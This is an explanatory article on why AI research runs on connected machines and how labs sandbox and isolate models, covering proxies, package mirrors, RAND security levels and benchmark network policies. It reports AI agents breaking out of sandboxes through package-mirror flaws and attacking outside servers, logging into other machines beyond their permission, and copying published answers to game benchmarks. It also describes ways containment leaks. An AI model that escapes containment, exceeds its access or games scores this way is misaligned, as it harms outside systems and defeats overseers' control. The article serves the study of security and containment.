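# Why AI research runs on internet-connected machines, and how AI laboratories secure them

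## What do connected, sandboxed and air-gapped mean in AI research?

Researchers build almost all artificial intelligence on computers that can reach the public internet. They write code on ordinary laptops, run experiments on rented machines in data centers, and train their largest models on clusters of specialized chips that receive software and data from elsewhere. The exceptions, machines with no outside connection, are mainly some supercomputers, computers on classified government networks, and computers that hold protected data such as medical records. Their operators usually isolate them to keep information secret rather than to protect against an AI system.

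The word "online" can refer to two different things here. A researcher's own computer may be able to open connections to the internet, directly or through an intermediary, which makes it a connected machine. Separately, a model in training or under test may be able to reach live websites through the software it operates. The answers can differ within one office: a researcher with a web browser open may be testing a model that has no way to load a page. In October 2026 two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, cut off live internet access for models in internal evaluations and in frontier training respectively, while researchers' own machines changed little. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time.)

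### The machines of one project

Suppose a team wants to train a language model, test it and sell access to it. The work starts on laptops, which exchange code, documents and messages with outside computers all day, often over networks that the employer does not run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND, noted that AI researchers' code sits on developers' hard drives and in collaboration tools, and that research can take place in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights.

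A researcher logs in from the laptop to a development server, usually a slice of a larger machine in a data center. This server downloads software libraries, datasets and published models, and sends code to a shared repository. AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line, now work on such machines too. An agent on a staff machine can reach whatever the machine can reach, unless a further barrier restricts it. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI described one that logged in to other live cloud machines under its owner's name without good reason, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines.

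The arithmetic of training needs no internet connection, since the chips exchange numbers with one another and read data from nearby storage. Connections are used for the work around it, such as bringing in data and software and letting engineers log in from elsewhere to watch the run. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success, the tasks may also involve running code or browsing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates how varied this work is. After models under test broke into outside systems in July 2026, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume.

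The weights go into storage that has little need of the open internet, since it exchanges files with the training cluster and the machines that run the finished model. In a report on protecting weights from theft, RAND (2024) pointed out that most uses of them do not require free access to the whole file, so a company can put a narrow interface in front of them. By then, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI had said that its protections for unreleased weights included private network links, restrictions on egress (traffic leaving a network) and a rule that several people must approve any grant of access.

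For an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves, the team often gives the model a sandbox to work in. A sandbox is a restricted software environment where code runs apart from the host computer. The model's weights normally stay outside it, on servers with AI chips, and a program carries the model's commands into the sandbox and the results back. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the July incident that it gave each run its own environment with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The company set network limits separately, so some workloads were supposed to have no internet access and others had limited browsing.

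The last machine in the chain is the serving system, which answers customers' requests. It has to be online almost constantly and use the weights to produce its answers. RAND treated this as a basic constraint on how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

### Containers, virtual machines, proxies and mirrors

Most of the barriers between these machines are software. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but the program still shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its operating system, and runs under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Code that breaks out of a container reaches the host. To break out of a virtual machine, code has to get past the hypervisor, which usually has fewer points to attack. Engineers often run containers inside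 virtual machines so that code would have to break out of both.

Neither determines what the code inside may contact. Code in a well-sealed container with an open network connection can attack any website without escaping the container. OpenAI's August 2026 post accordingly lists separate requirements for workload isolation, which confines untrusted code, and network isolation, which restricts its outbound connections.

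Engineers narrow those routes with intermediaries. A proxy is a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. It can block every destination that isn't on an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, and record the traffic it passes. A package mirror is an internal store of the free software libraries on which nearly all AI code depends, so a container can install a library without contacting the public registry. Some mirrors hold a fixed set of copies. Others fetch a library from the internet when somebody first requests it, which makes the mirror itself a connected machine and gives the container an indirect path to the internet. OpenAI's research containers used internal mirrors and, for some workloads, a web cache that supplied internet content under central controls. In July 2026, the agents got out mainly through flaws in the mirror software.

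Consumer products have the same arrangement. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that code running in ChatGPT's container could not open general outbound connections. The standard installers for Python and JavaScript libraries still worked through internal proxies, and a separate privileged function could download files from selected public addresses. So "no internet access" was a fair description of the code a user might write there, but not of the whole container.

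### Degrees of connection

| Set-up | What it can reach | What enforces the limit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open laptop | Any site, from any network its owner joins | Little beyond the company's security software | Writing code, reading, meetings |
| Cloud machine with free egress | Any public address; rules usually restrict only incoming connections | Firewall settings | Experiments, development |
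| Cluster behind an allowlist and a package mirror | Approved destinations and internal copies of public software | Firewall and proxy rules | Training runs |
| Sandbox without internet inside a connected network | Internal services only, such as the mirror | Settings on the host and the surrounding network | Evaluations, reinforcement learning |
| Air-gapped network | Only machines on the same network; staff carry data across on physical media | The absence of any link, by wire or radio | Highly sensitive data, some backups |
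| Air-gapped classified facility | The same, inside a building that keeps out phones and uncleared people | The absence of any link, plus walls, guards and vetting | State secrets |

The last two rows can overlap in AI proposals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for an air-gapped network in buildings modeled on American intelligence facilities. The draft permits encrypted links between the network's own sites.

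The important distinction in the table is between the sandbox and the air-gapped network. *What is an air gap?*, an IBM explainer by Flinders and Smalley, defines an air gap as physical isolation, where a computer cannot physically connect to other systems. TechTarget uses the term more loosely, to include "logical" air gaps, in which systems share a network and only measures such as encryption and access permissions separate them. This looser definition is nearly useless for AI research because it would cover many ordinary cloud set-ups.

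A shared cloud machine with its internet access switched off is still physically connected to a network. The provider's management software and administrators reach it over that network, and other customers' programs may be running on the same hardware with full access to the web. The machine's internet access is blocked by a rule in a configuration file, which can fail if somebody mistypes it, somebody with the right password changes it, or a program finds a flaw in the software that applies it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during a test by an outside evaluation firm, Irregular, although the testers had told the models they had no access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not need a sophisticated escape. An air-gapped network has no link to the internet, so the same mistake there would not have given the models access.

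Air gaps can also fail, though by other routes, partly because people still have to carry data in and out. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks and attacks that read a machine's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions.

### Three purposes of isolation

People isolate AI systems to keep thieves away from the weights, to keep protected data from getting out, or to keep a model from acting on the outside world. A measure that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

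Take a cap on how fast data may leave the place where the weights are stored. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and at one megabit per second a single terabyte takes about three months to copy. That is a serious obstacle for a thief. A model that wants to send a ten-kilobyte attack to a website needs less than a tenth of a second at the same speed, so the cap does nothing to contain it. (Even against theft its value is in dispute. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap to live with, while others thought them ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.)

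A test can be separated from sensitive data and still have internet access. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, but this did not keep the models off the internet. When the company reviewed its records in July 2026, it found transcripts in which its model Claude might have gone online, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

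A sandbox without internet access can contain a model without making its weights any safer, because the weights are on other machines. A thief with a stolen employee password would go for the storage or serving system, not the sandbox. In August 2026, OpenAI listed more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and further control over access to weights as separate pieces of work.

Some security measures serve more than one purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic as part of tightening access to its systems. This would hinder both a thief and a misbehaving model.

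### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report set out a common scale for security against theft of model weights. It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full, including the people, time and money available to each class of operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable effort |
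|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but real access |
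| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The assurance is weaker at higher security levels. RAND says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them. The step from SL3 to SL4 is larger than it looks from the budgets, because the top cyber powers can mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year.

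RAND attached benchmark measures to each level, and physical isolation starts at SL4. SL2 requires weights to be stored only on servers, so a company that lets researchers keep them on laptops does not meet it. SL3 adds dedicated devices and interfaces that resist copying. SL4 adds isolated storage with a hardware limit on output, and SL5 adds a completely isolated network for all weights except those in production use. In 2024, RAND judged that off-the-shelf tools and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was not yet achievable. The experts behind the report disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

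Companies do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were well behind.

The 2024 levels cover little besides the copying of weights, so a high rating would not show that a model under test cannot reach a website. They also fit poorly with a company's research ideas, because a new training technique may take only a few sentences to explain, and an employee can reveal it in conversation however secure the network is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built a parallel scale for research ideas. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 with its weights and level 2 with its methods.

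## How many researchers work on connected machines, and how many isolate systems for safety?

Nobody appears to have counted either group, and no published survey seems to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers whether their machines can reach the internet or whether they cut models off from it because of what a model might do. An estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as where academics run their experiments, how often machines download AI software from public servers, and how the designers of well-known tests set up the environments models work in. This evidence is fairly good for estimating how many researchers work on connected machines, but poor for estimating how many isolate their systems.

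### Academic computing

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computers they could use. Of the researchers, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most relied on machines their institution owned, and a typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for a few days at a time.

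Khandelwal and colleagues explain the 85% figure by price. A machine with eight high-end GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. The figure is not evidence of isolation, because a machine in a university basement can be just as connected as one in Amazon's data centers. Some respondents complained of limited connectivity, but they meant the links between machines in the same cluster, and 41% said their cluster had no support for running one job across several machines.

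The sample was small and leaned toward people who are online a lot. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter, and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. Researchers who work only inside isolated facilities were less likely to see the invitation.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes similar equipment. In David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, researchers tested new methods on personal workstations with one GPU each, then moved larger experiments to machines shared across the department or university. Another participant had looked into cloud services and then built GPU servers for two research groups of about 20 people each. These examples make full isolation unlikely, because a researcher whose workstation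 had no network link would have to carry each new version of an experiment to the shared machines by hand, but they don't settle whether the machines are online.

### Software downloads

Public download counts give more direct evidence of connection, because a machine must be online to add to them. PyTorch is a free software library for building and training neural networks, and most users install it from PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. In early June 2026, pepy.tech's *torch* page showed 86.8 million downloads of PyTorch over the previous 30 days and 1.78 billion since counting began. For Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face for running and training published models, PyPI Stats' *transformers* page showed 124.6 million downloads in a month.

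These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The *torch* page on a separate site, also called PyPI Stats, lists only 57.1 million downloads of PyTorch over 30 days. That total is inconsistent with the site's own daily figures. The lowest daily count is 2.0 million, so the 30-day total should be at least 60 million.

The download counts also don't measure the number of people using the software. Many software projects reinstall everything they need each time a programmer changes the code, and PyPI Stats' *FAQs* explain that every figure includes these automated builds, with no easy way to separate them. In pepy.tech's data, version 1.10.2 of PyTorch, long out of date, still accounted for 5.4% of downloads over the last quarter, probably because scripts repeated an old installation rather than because thousands of researchers chose it. Human activity does have some effect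 on the counts, since downloads averaged 3.3 million on Thursdays and 2.3 million on Saturdays.

Package mirrors, the internal stores of software described above, have the opposite effect and make the counts too low. A company can fetch a library once and install it on thousands of machines, and PyPI Stats notes that mirrors do not report those later downloads. The counts are therefore least informative about the large AI companies. They also can't show what share of machines are offline, because an air-gapped machine never appears in them. If an employee downloads PyTorch on a connected laptop and carries it to an air-gapped machine on a disk, the public count records only the laptop's download. The counts do show that downloading AI software over the internet is routine on a very large scale, which would be hard to explain if offline work were common.

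### AI companies

The best available evidence on the companies that train frontier models is Thiergart's guess, from May 2025, that most of them were below SL4, the level at which RAND's requirements for physical isolation begin. If the guess was right, most of these companies had not yet physically isolated their model weights. They are unlikely to have isolated researchers' everyday machines first, since these are usually less valuable targets and far more awkward to disconnect.

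The task force that Thiergart co-leads set out to give American AI laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, which also implies that they did not have it in 2025. The estimate is now more than a year old, and a company could have isolated a small part of its research without telling anyone. But no leading company appears to have claimed that it does its ordinary research offline.

### Benchmarks with an open network

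The evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI agents. Agents run commands as they work on these tasks, so a benchmark's designers have to decide where the commands run and what they can reach. The designers often publish these decisions, whereas companies rarely describe their private tests in the same detail.

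Several coding benchmarks leave the network open. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks from a command line, such as compiling old software or configuring a web server. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench as a permissive sandbox in which agents can change their containers freely, and reports that another benchmark, FeatureBench, gives agents unrestricted internet access.

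Terminal-Bench runs on a framework called Harbor, which lets the designer of each task choose between open internet access, no network, and an allowlist. Tensorlake, a company whose sandboxes work with the framework, lists open access as the default, and a sample task file from Harbor has the internet switched on too. The documentation, Harbor's *Network Policy*, mentions two reasons why a designer might restrict access: security and reward hacking. (Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended.)

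SWE-bench and similar tests measure how well models fix reported bugs in real software projects, and the agent software that runs the models sometimes includes web browsing tools. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) list web access among the flaws that can distort a benchmark's scores. They reviewed 13 software repair benchmarks and datasets and found that most had at least one of the listed flaws, though not necessarily web access.

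The bugs in these benchmarks come from public projects, so the correct fix is usually already on the web. In several runs, Le and colleagues saw an agent search for the bug report's number and copy the published fix word for word. This shows that an open network can spoil a result, but they did not measure how often it happens.

Restricting internet access may lower an agent's scores, although the size of the effect is hard to determine. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each, under increasingly strict policies. In the open condition, the agent had full administrative rights and unrestricted internet access. Under the strictest policy, it had no administrative rights and could reach only approved sites and write to only a few folders. Success rates under that policy were 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower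 than in the open condition for all 12 combinations, and the average cost of a task was 16% to 167% higher.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, most or all of the loss came from removing administrative rights rather than from restricting the network. Davidovich and colleagues also tested an intermediate policy that removed only those rights. Under that policy, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding the network and file restrictions lowered it only to 53.9%. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then recovered slightly to 74.9% with the added restrictions. The strictest policy still let agents reach approved sites, so the experiment does not show how well they would do offline.

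### Isolation to protect the score

Other designers cut agents off from the internet, usually to keep their measurements accurate. *RecreationWorld* (2026) has agents rebuild an application after seeing only how it behaves on the screen. The environment blocks outside traffic because an agent with internet access could download the original source code, and the test would then measure copying. On Windows and macOS, a firewall blocks every connection that is not explicitly allowed. On Ubuntu, a filter restricts traffic from the agent's user account. For web tasks, the sandbox has no route to the internet, only narrow relays to the application under study and to the model.

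*FutureSim* (2026) replays the news day by day to test whether agents can forecast real events. An agent with live web access could look up what happened next, so *FutureSim* blocks web searches and every outside address except those of the companies that run the models. The agent can read only stored articles published up to the simulated date.

Some measures against cheating leave the network open. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a test of writing fast physics simulations, forbids agents to use online resources and turns off built-in web search where the agent software allows it. After each run, another model, Claude Opus 5, checks the logs and code for network access. Any violation counts as a failure.

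Auditing the logs after a run works reasonably well for scoring, because the designers can still throw out the run. It would be nearly useless for preventing harm, because the agent may already have attacked somebody's server by the time the auditor reads the logs. A firewall installed to prevent cheating, however, stops attacks as well as downloads. A count of groups that isolate models for safety will therefore miss some models that are well contained for other reasons.

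*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how coding agents manage their memory over several sessions, runs agents in sandboxes that are not offline. Its containers hide the reference solutions and scoring files from the agent. The designers checked this with three live tests, including one that checked that a container could not read a planted file. But the agent software inside the container needs to contact a hosted model, so the container has an ordinary network connection. The designers instruct the agent not to use it for anything else. The paper therefore claims only that files are isolated and says that the outside network is "reachable in principle".

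*DreamBench-SWE* and *FutureSim* both run the agent software inside the sandbox and the model elsewhere, so the software needs a network connection to reach the model. *FutureSim* allows connections to the model provider and blocks the rest, while *DreamBench-SWE* relies on the agent to follow an instruction. A reader who saw only the word "sandboxed" could not distinguish the two.

### Isolation against harm

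The clearest public case of isolation meant to prevent harm comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. According to the institute's documentation, Inspect's standard tools for running shell commands, running Python code and editing text all require a sandbox. In its sandboxing guidance, the institute distinguishes between tool, host and network isolation. It says that host isolation keeps a model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the host machine, and that network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet.

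Inspect lets researchers isolate a model, but how tightly they do so depends on their settings and on where they run the test. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, runs Inspect tasks on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *sandbox network isolation*, each task's network rules come from its own file. On METR's main set-up, Hawk adds fixed rules, including one that blocks access to the private cloud network. The fixed rules do not apply when a researcher runs the same task on a local machine in Docker, a common container program. METR advises users of other hosting companies to verify the isolation before they rely on it.

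Training can involve the same precautions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusual in describing how its developers control the network for agents and why. The report warns that unrestricted agents can harm outside systems, whether through their behavior or through the sheer number of requests, and that they can also find ways to hack their rewards. (Thousands of agents that each load a page for an innocent reason could still overwhelm a small website.)

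Each Beam sandbox has a separate program that receives all of its network traffic and passes on only what the rules allow. The program can redirect a request for a software package to an internal mirror or a fixed copy. Permitted traffic then goes through a shared gateway, which logs each sandbox's requests. To let the system inspect encrypted connections, the developers made the sandboxes trust the developers' own digital certificate. These sandboxes are much more tightly controlled than an open container, but some traffic still reaches outside services, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

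Companies that sell agents have their own reasons to be cautious. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in the cloud with internet access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* attributes this default to security and safety risks: hostile instructions hidden in web pages, theft of code or passwords, malicious software, and material with license restrictions. These risks mainly threaten the customer, not the rest of the internet. Scripts that prepare the environment still run with full internet access before the agent takes over.

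The table compares seven set-ups. Terminal-Bench and Inspect are widely used, and the others come from recent papers.

| Benchmark or tool | Does the model work in a sandbox? | Internet by default | Reason for any limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, run with Harbor | Yes, a container | On, unless the task restricts it | Security or reward hacking | Harbor; Tensorlake |
| FeatureBench | Yes | On | No limit | Davidovich and colleagues |
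| DreamBench-SWE | Yes, a container | On, though the instructions forbid its use | Hiding answers and scoring files | *DreamBench-SWE* |
| GPUPhysBench | Yes, a container | Forbidden by rule, with a check afterwards | Cheating | *GPUPhysBench* |
| RecreationWorld | Yes, under a restricted user account | Off, with narrow exceptions | Copying of the original source code | *RecreationWorld* |
| FutureSim | Yes | Off, except for model providers | Knowledge of later events | *FutureSim* |
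| Inspect, run on Hawk | Yes, for tools that run code | Set by each task | Escape from the host and effects on outside systems | UK AISI; METR |

All seven cases use sandboxes to run code, but only two clearly turn the internet off by default, and both do so to protect the measurement. Only Inspect explicitly mentions harm to outside systems as a concern, though "security" in Harbor could mean several things. Seven cases are too few to estimate a percentage, and they probably make isolation look more common than it is, because designers who have thought about isolation are more likely to write about it.

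### Commercial agents

The data on commercial agents are more complete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browsers and tools for automating office work. It found public documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of them, mainly browser agents and programming tools. For another nine, it found no documented safeguards against harmful actions.

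Some of the other 21 may also run in a sandbox. Staufer and colleagues recorded only public information and did no tests, and for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index they found nothing either way. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Nine is therefore a minimum for sandboxing, and we can infer little from it about internet access. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, has a sandboxed command line with limited network access, but it also has a virtual browser for visiting websites. A company's products are also weak evidence of how it treats models in its own laboratories. Since companies disclose so little about the agents they sell to the public, outsiders can hardly expect to learn how they isolate unreleased ones.

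### From early proposals to practice

Researchers proposed confining advanced AI for safety before the systems that now raise the problem existed. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), considered existing proposals too burdensome for competitive projects and looked for lighter ones. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) suggested rules for building reliable sandboxes. Practice followed slowly enough that *Guillotine* (2025), a design for hypervisors to contain a malicious AI, could still describe itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first paper to work out confinement in detail at the level of computer systems.

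By 2026, sandboxes had become a normal way to run code that a model writes, and leading companies intended at least some of their tests to be offline. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how models at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reached the internet during tests meant to be offline, through a software flaw or a configuration mistake.

The evidence suggests that nearly all AI researchers, in both companies and universities, work on connected machines. Sandboxes are common wherever agents run code, but a smaller share of researchers cut those sandboxes off from the internet, and many of them do so to keep their measurements valid. Before the summer of 2026, researchers who isolated sandboxes mainly to prevent harm were probably a small minority, concentrated in government testing, specialist evaluation groups and parts of the leading companies. Quite large errors in the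 data would not change the estimate for connected machines, but they might change the estimate for isolation, because companies disclose little about their internal tests and a "sandboxed" model often still has network access through a package mirror, a setup script or the connection to its own provider.

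## Why is AI research done online?

AI researchers work on connected machines mainly because almost every step of an experiment uses something that another organization stores or runs. An offline team can keep its own copies of most of these things, but it has to know in advance what it will need, and researchers trying something new often don't know.

### What stops without a connection

A typical AI program contains a modest amount of its authors' own code and depends on dozens of public libraries, which depend on other libraries. When a researcher installs a library, an installer program looks up each of its dependencies in a public repository such as PyPI and downloads a compatible version. Without a connection, the installation fails at the first library that isn't already on the machine. AI agents need the same repositories because they must often install a program's libraries before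 they can repair it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in 2026 that a pre-release OpenAI model had escaped from a sandbox with no path to the open internet except a single internal service, which the company had kept for fetching software packages.

Most teams keep their code on a hosting service such as GitHub. Git, the underlying program, works offline because every copy of a project normally includes its full history. But without the service, colleagues stop receiving each other's changes, and automatic tests that run on the hosting company's machines don't start. The team also misses corrections that people outside the team contribute to the public code it uses.

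Few academic groups can afford to train a large language model, so much academic work on language models depends on downloading one that a company has published and then studying or modifying it. Companies that train their own models collect training data from the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists material from the company's web crawler, GPTBot, and data that OpenAI accessed through partnerships with third parties. A crawler has to be online, though the training cluster does not.

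Researchers who rent a machine in someone else's data center control it entirely over a network. If the link fails, a training run may carry on, but the team can't inspect it or start another. Shared university clusters work in much the same way, so the many academics without a cloud budget also depend on a network. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that model weights need to be available online to be useful, both for training new models and for serving customers. The argument is stronger for customers than for researchers, who could reach the training machines over a private line instead of the public internet.

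During training, a program usually reports its settings and error rate to a tracking service, whose charts researchers use to compare runs. Some programs stop with an error if they can't log in to the service. Others keep running without live charts, so a run that has gone wrong can waste days of computing before anyone notices. Engineers also watch long runs from home, sometimes at night, and teams may be spread over several cities. If the cluster has no outside link, they all have to go to the building that houses it.

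AI coding assistants mostly run on their provider's servers, because the best models are too large for a laptop and their owners don't release the weights. The assistant sends parts of the researcher's code to the provider and receives suggestions or commands, so it stops working when the connection drops. A company that makes its own models can run an assistant inside its own network, and a university group can do the same with a published model, though usually a weaker one.

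Reinforcement learning is another reason to give models internet access. To teach a model to search the web, developers give it a question, let it send queries and open pages, and reward it if the final answer is right. The model chooses each query after reading the previous results, so the developers can't predict which pages it will request. A stored copy of the web may lack those pages, while the live web returns something for almost any request, even if only a login form or an error message. But live browsing is riskier in training than in a finished product because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

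### Reproducing one result, online and offline

Suppose a researcher wants to check a paper's claim that a new method improves the scores of a published 70-billion-parameter language model on a set of mathematics problems. The paper's code is public, and the researcher has a newly delivered machine with several GPUs. If the machine is connected to the internet, the check may take only half a dozen commands, because the software fetches most of what it needs automatically. The table lists what the software fetches or contacts.

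| What the machine needs | Usual source | Offline substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and system tools | Repositories of the chip maker and the operating system | Installers for the exact version of the operating system |
| Container image, a prepared set of files and programs | Public image registry | The image, saved as a file |
| The paper's code | GitHub | A copy of the project and of any other projects it links to |
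| Python libraries, often more than 100 | PyPI | A folder of package files for the same Python version and type of processor |
| Model weights | Hugging Face, often after the user accepts a license | A copy on a disk |
| The mathematics problems | Hugging Face or the authors' own site | A copy on a disk |
| Small files that the code requests while it runs, such as a vocabulary file or a scoring script | Various sites | Copies in the folders where the program looks for them |
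| A place to record results | Hosted tracking service | Log files on the machine |
| Grades for written answers, if the paper used a commercial model as the judge | The model provider's servers | Another model, which may grade differently |

The weights are by far the largest item. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A connection of one gigabit per second can download that in about 19 minutes if the server can supply the file at full speed, so a researcher can start the download and run the experiment the same morning.

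To repeat the task offline, the researcher first needs a connected machine to collect the files. If that machine has the same operating system and enough GPUs, the researcher can run the whole experiment on it once and copy everything the software downloaded. This is the reliable method, but it requires a second expensive machine. If the connected machine is a laptop, it can't practically run a model of this size, so the researcher must work out which files to collect by reading the code and instructions, and can easily miss some.

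The researcher then copies the files to a portable drive, along with a checksum for each (a short code, computed from the contents, that reveals any change). After carrying the drive to the offline machine, the researcher checks the files against their checksums and sets the installer and the model library to look only in local folders, which standard tools allow. At 500 megabytes per second, copying the weights takes just under five minutes each way, so the physical transfer can be faster than the download.

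The approval process makes the transfer slow. A site that guards secrets will normally require somebody to scan incoming media and check that the contents are allowed. If this takes one eight-hour working day, the researcher waits about 25 times as long for the weights as a colleague with an internet connection. If the program then stops because a vocabulary file of a few kilobytes is missing, the researcher loses another day.

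Transfer time over a network depends mostly on the size of the files, while under an approval process it depends on the number of requests. A researcher who discovers five missing files one after another would spend six working days on transfers, even though all five might download in under a second. Once everything is in place, the offline machine can repeat the experiment a hundred times with no further delay. Isolation therefore slows researchers more when they keep changing what they do than when their work is stable.

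The commercial judge is harder to move offline because its owner keeps the weights, so the researcher can't copy it. Scores from a different judge may not match those in the paper. A researcher working offline could therefore confirm that the code runs, but could not fully reproduce the result.

### Why OpenAI could not simply unplug its models

In September 2026, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had previously confirmed, explained on X why OpenAI didn't just disconnect its models from the internet. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which relays coverage by TechCrunch, the engineer wrote that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test the environments in which models train. The engineer said this made sandboxing harder than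 it sounded, but still considered the problem tractable.

An environment here consists of a task, the software a model needs to attempt it, and a program that scores the result. An environment for database repair might include a working database server, while one for office work might need an imitation email service. One fixed set of network rules won't suit them all, and a rule that suits an environment now may break it days later, after its designer has added a tool.

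If, for example, 1,000 researchers each needed one new outside resource a week, a security team would receive 200 requests every working day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day, the work of four or five people. A large AI company could easily pay for that, but ten minutes is hardly enough to judge whether an unfamiliar program opens a path to the internet, and each researcher would still have to wait for an answer.

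The engineer had an obvious interest in defending the company's security work, but OpenAI had described much the same difficulty in 2024, before its models broke into other people's servers. Its post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* called research workloads diverse and rapidly evolving, and said that researchers must have sufficient access to resources. Even so, by October 2026 OpenAI had taken live internet access away from frontier models in training. The obstacles the engineer described were real, but a company with enough money and a strong enough reason could overcome them.

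A programmer who had worked for about six years on an air-gapped network, and who drew on experience in the Israeli military, reached a similar conclusion in an online discussion about AI security. The programmer described the work as annoying but doable, and said an employer could do many things to make it more comfortable. The programmer also urged AI companies to isolate their networks early, because a company that waits until security is critical will have no time to experiment and will, for example, simply forbid working from home. A company that starts sooner can let people keep working from home while it tries alternatives, perhaps a second secure office near an employee's house.

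Another participant replied that AI tools are making offline work more costly. Anthropic's staff could use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, inside an isolated network only if Anthropic and Cursor's maker agreed to install it there. Staff might want ten more products, each with its own contract and computing needs. AI companies can partly avoid this by running their own models inside the network, which most other employers can't do.

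These remarks are informal, and the programmer was arguing for isolation. Military programmers also have less choice about their working conditions than AI researchers, who can leave for a competitor. Still, the account is evidence that people can write software for years without an internet connection.

### Needs and habits

A stored copy or an internal service could replace many of these dependencies. Others require a network but not the public internet, and a few require live contact with outside sites.

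| Dependency | Does it need the live internet? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Public software packages | No | An internal mirror with a fixed set of copies; new versions arrive late |
| Code hosting | No | A hosting server inside the network |
| Published models and datasets | Only for the first download | An internal library |
| Gathering new training data from the web | Yes | None, but a separate machine can do it and pass the files on |
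| Rented computing | It needs a network | A private line, or the team's own machines |
| Experiment tracking | No | A tracking server inside the network |
| Remote staff | They need a network | Encrypted links between secure offices |
| AI coding assistants | Only if an outside company runs the model | A model on internal servers |
| Training a model to search and browse | Mostly not, according to OpenAI | Stored and simulated pages |
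| Testing a model against real online conditions | Disputed | Replicas of real systems |

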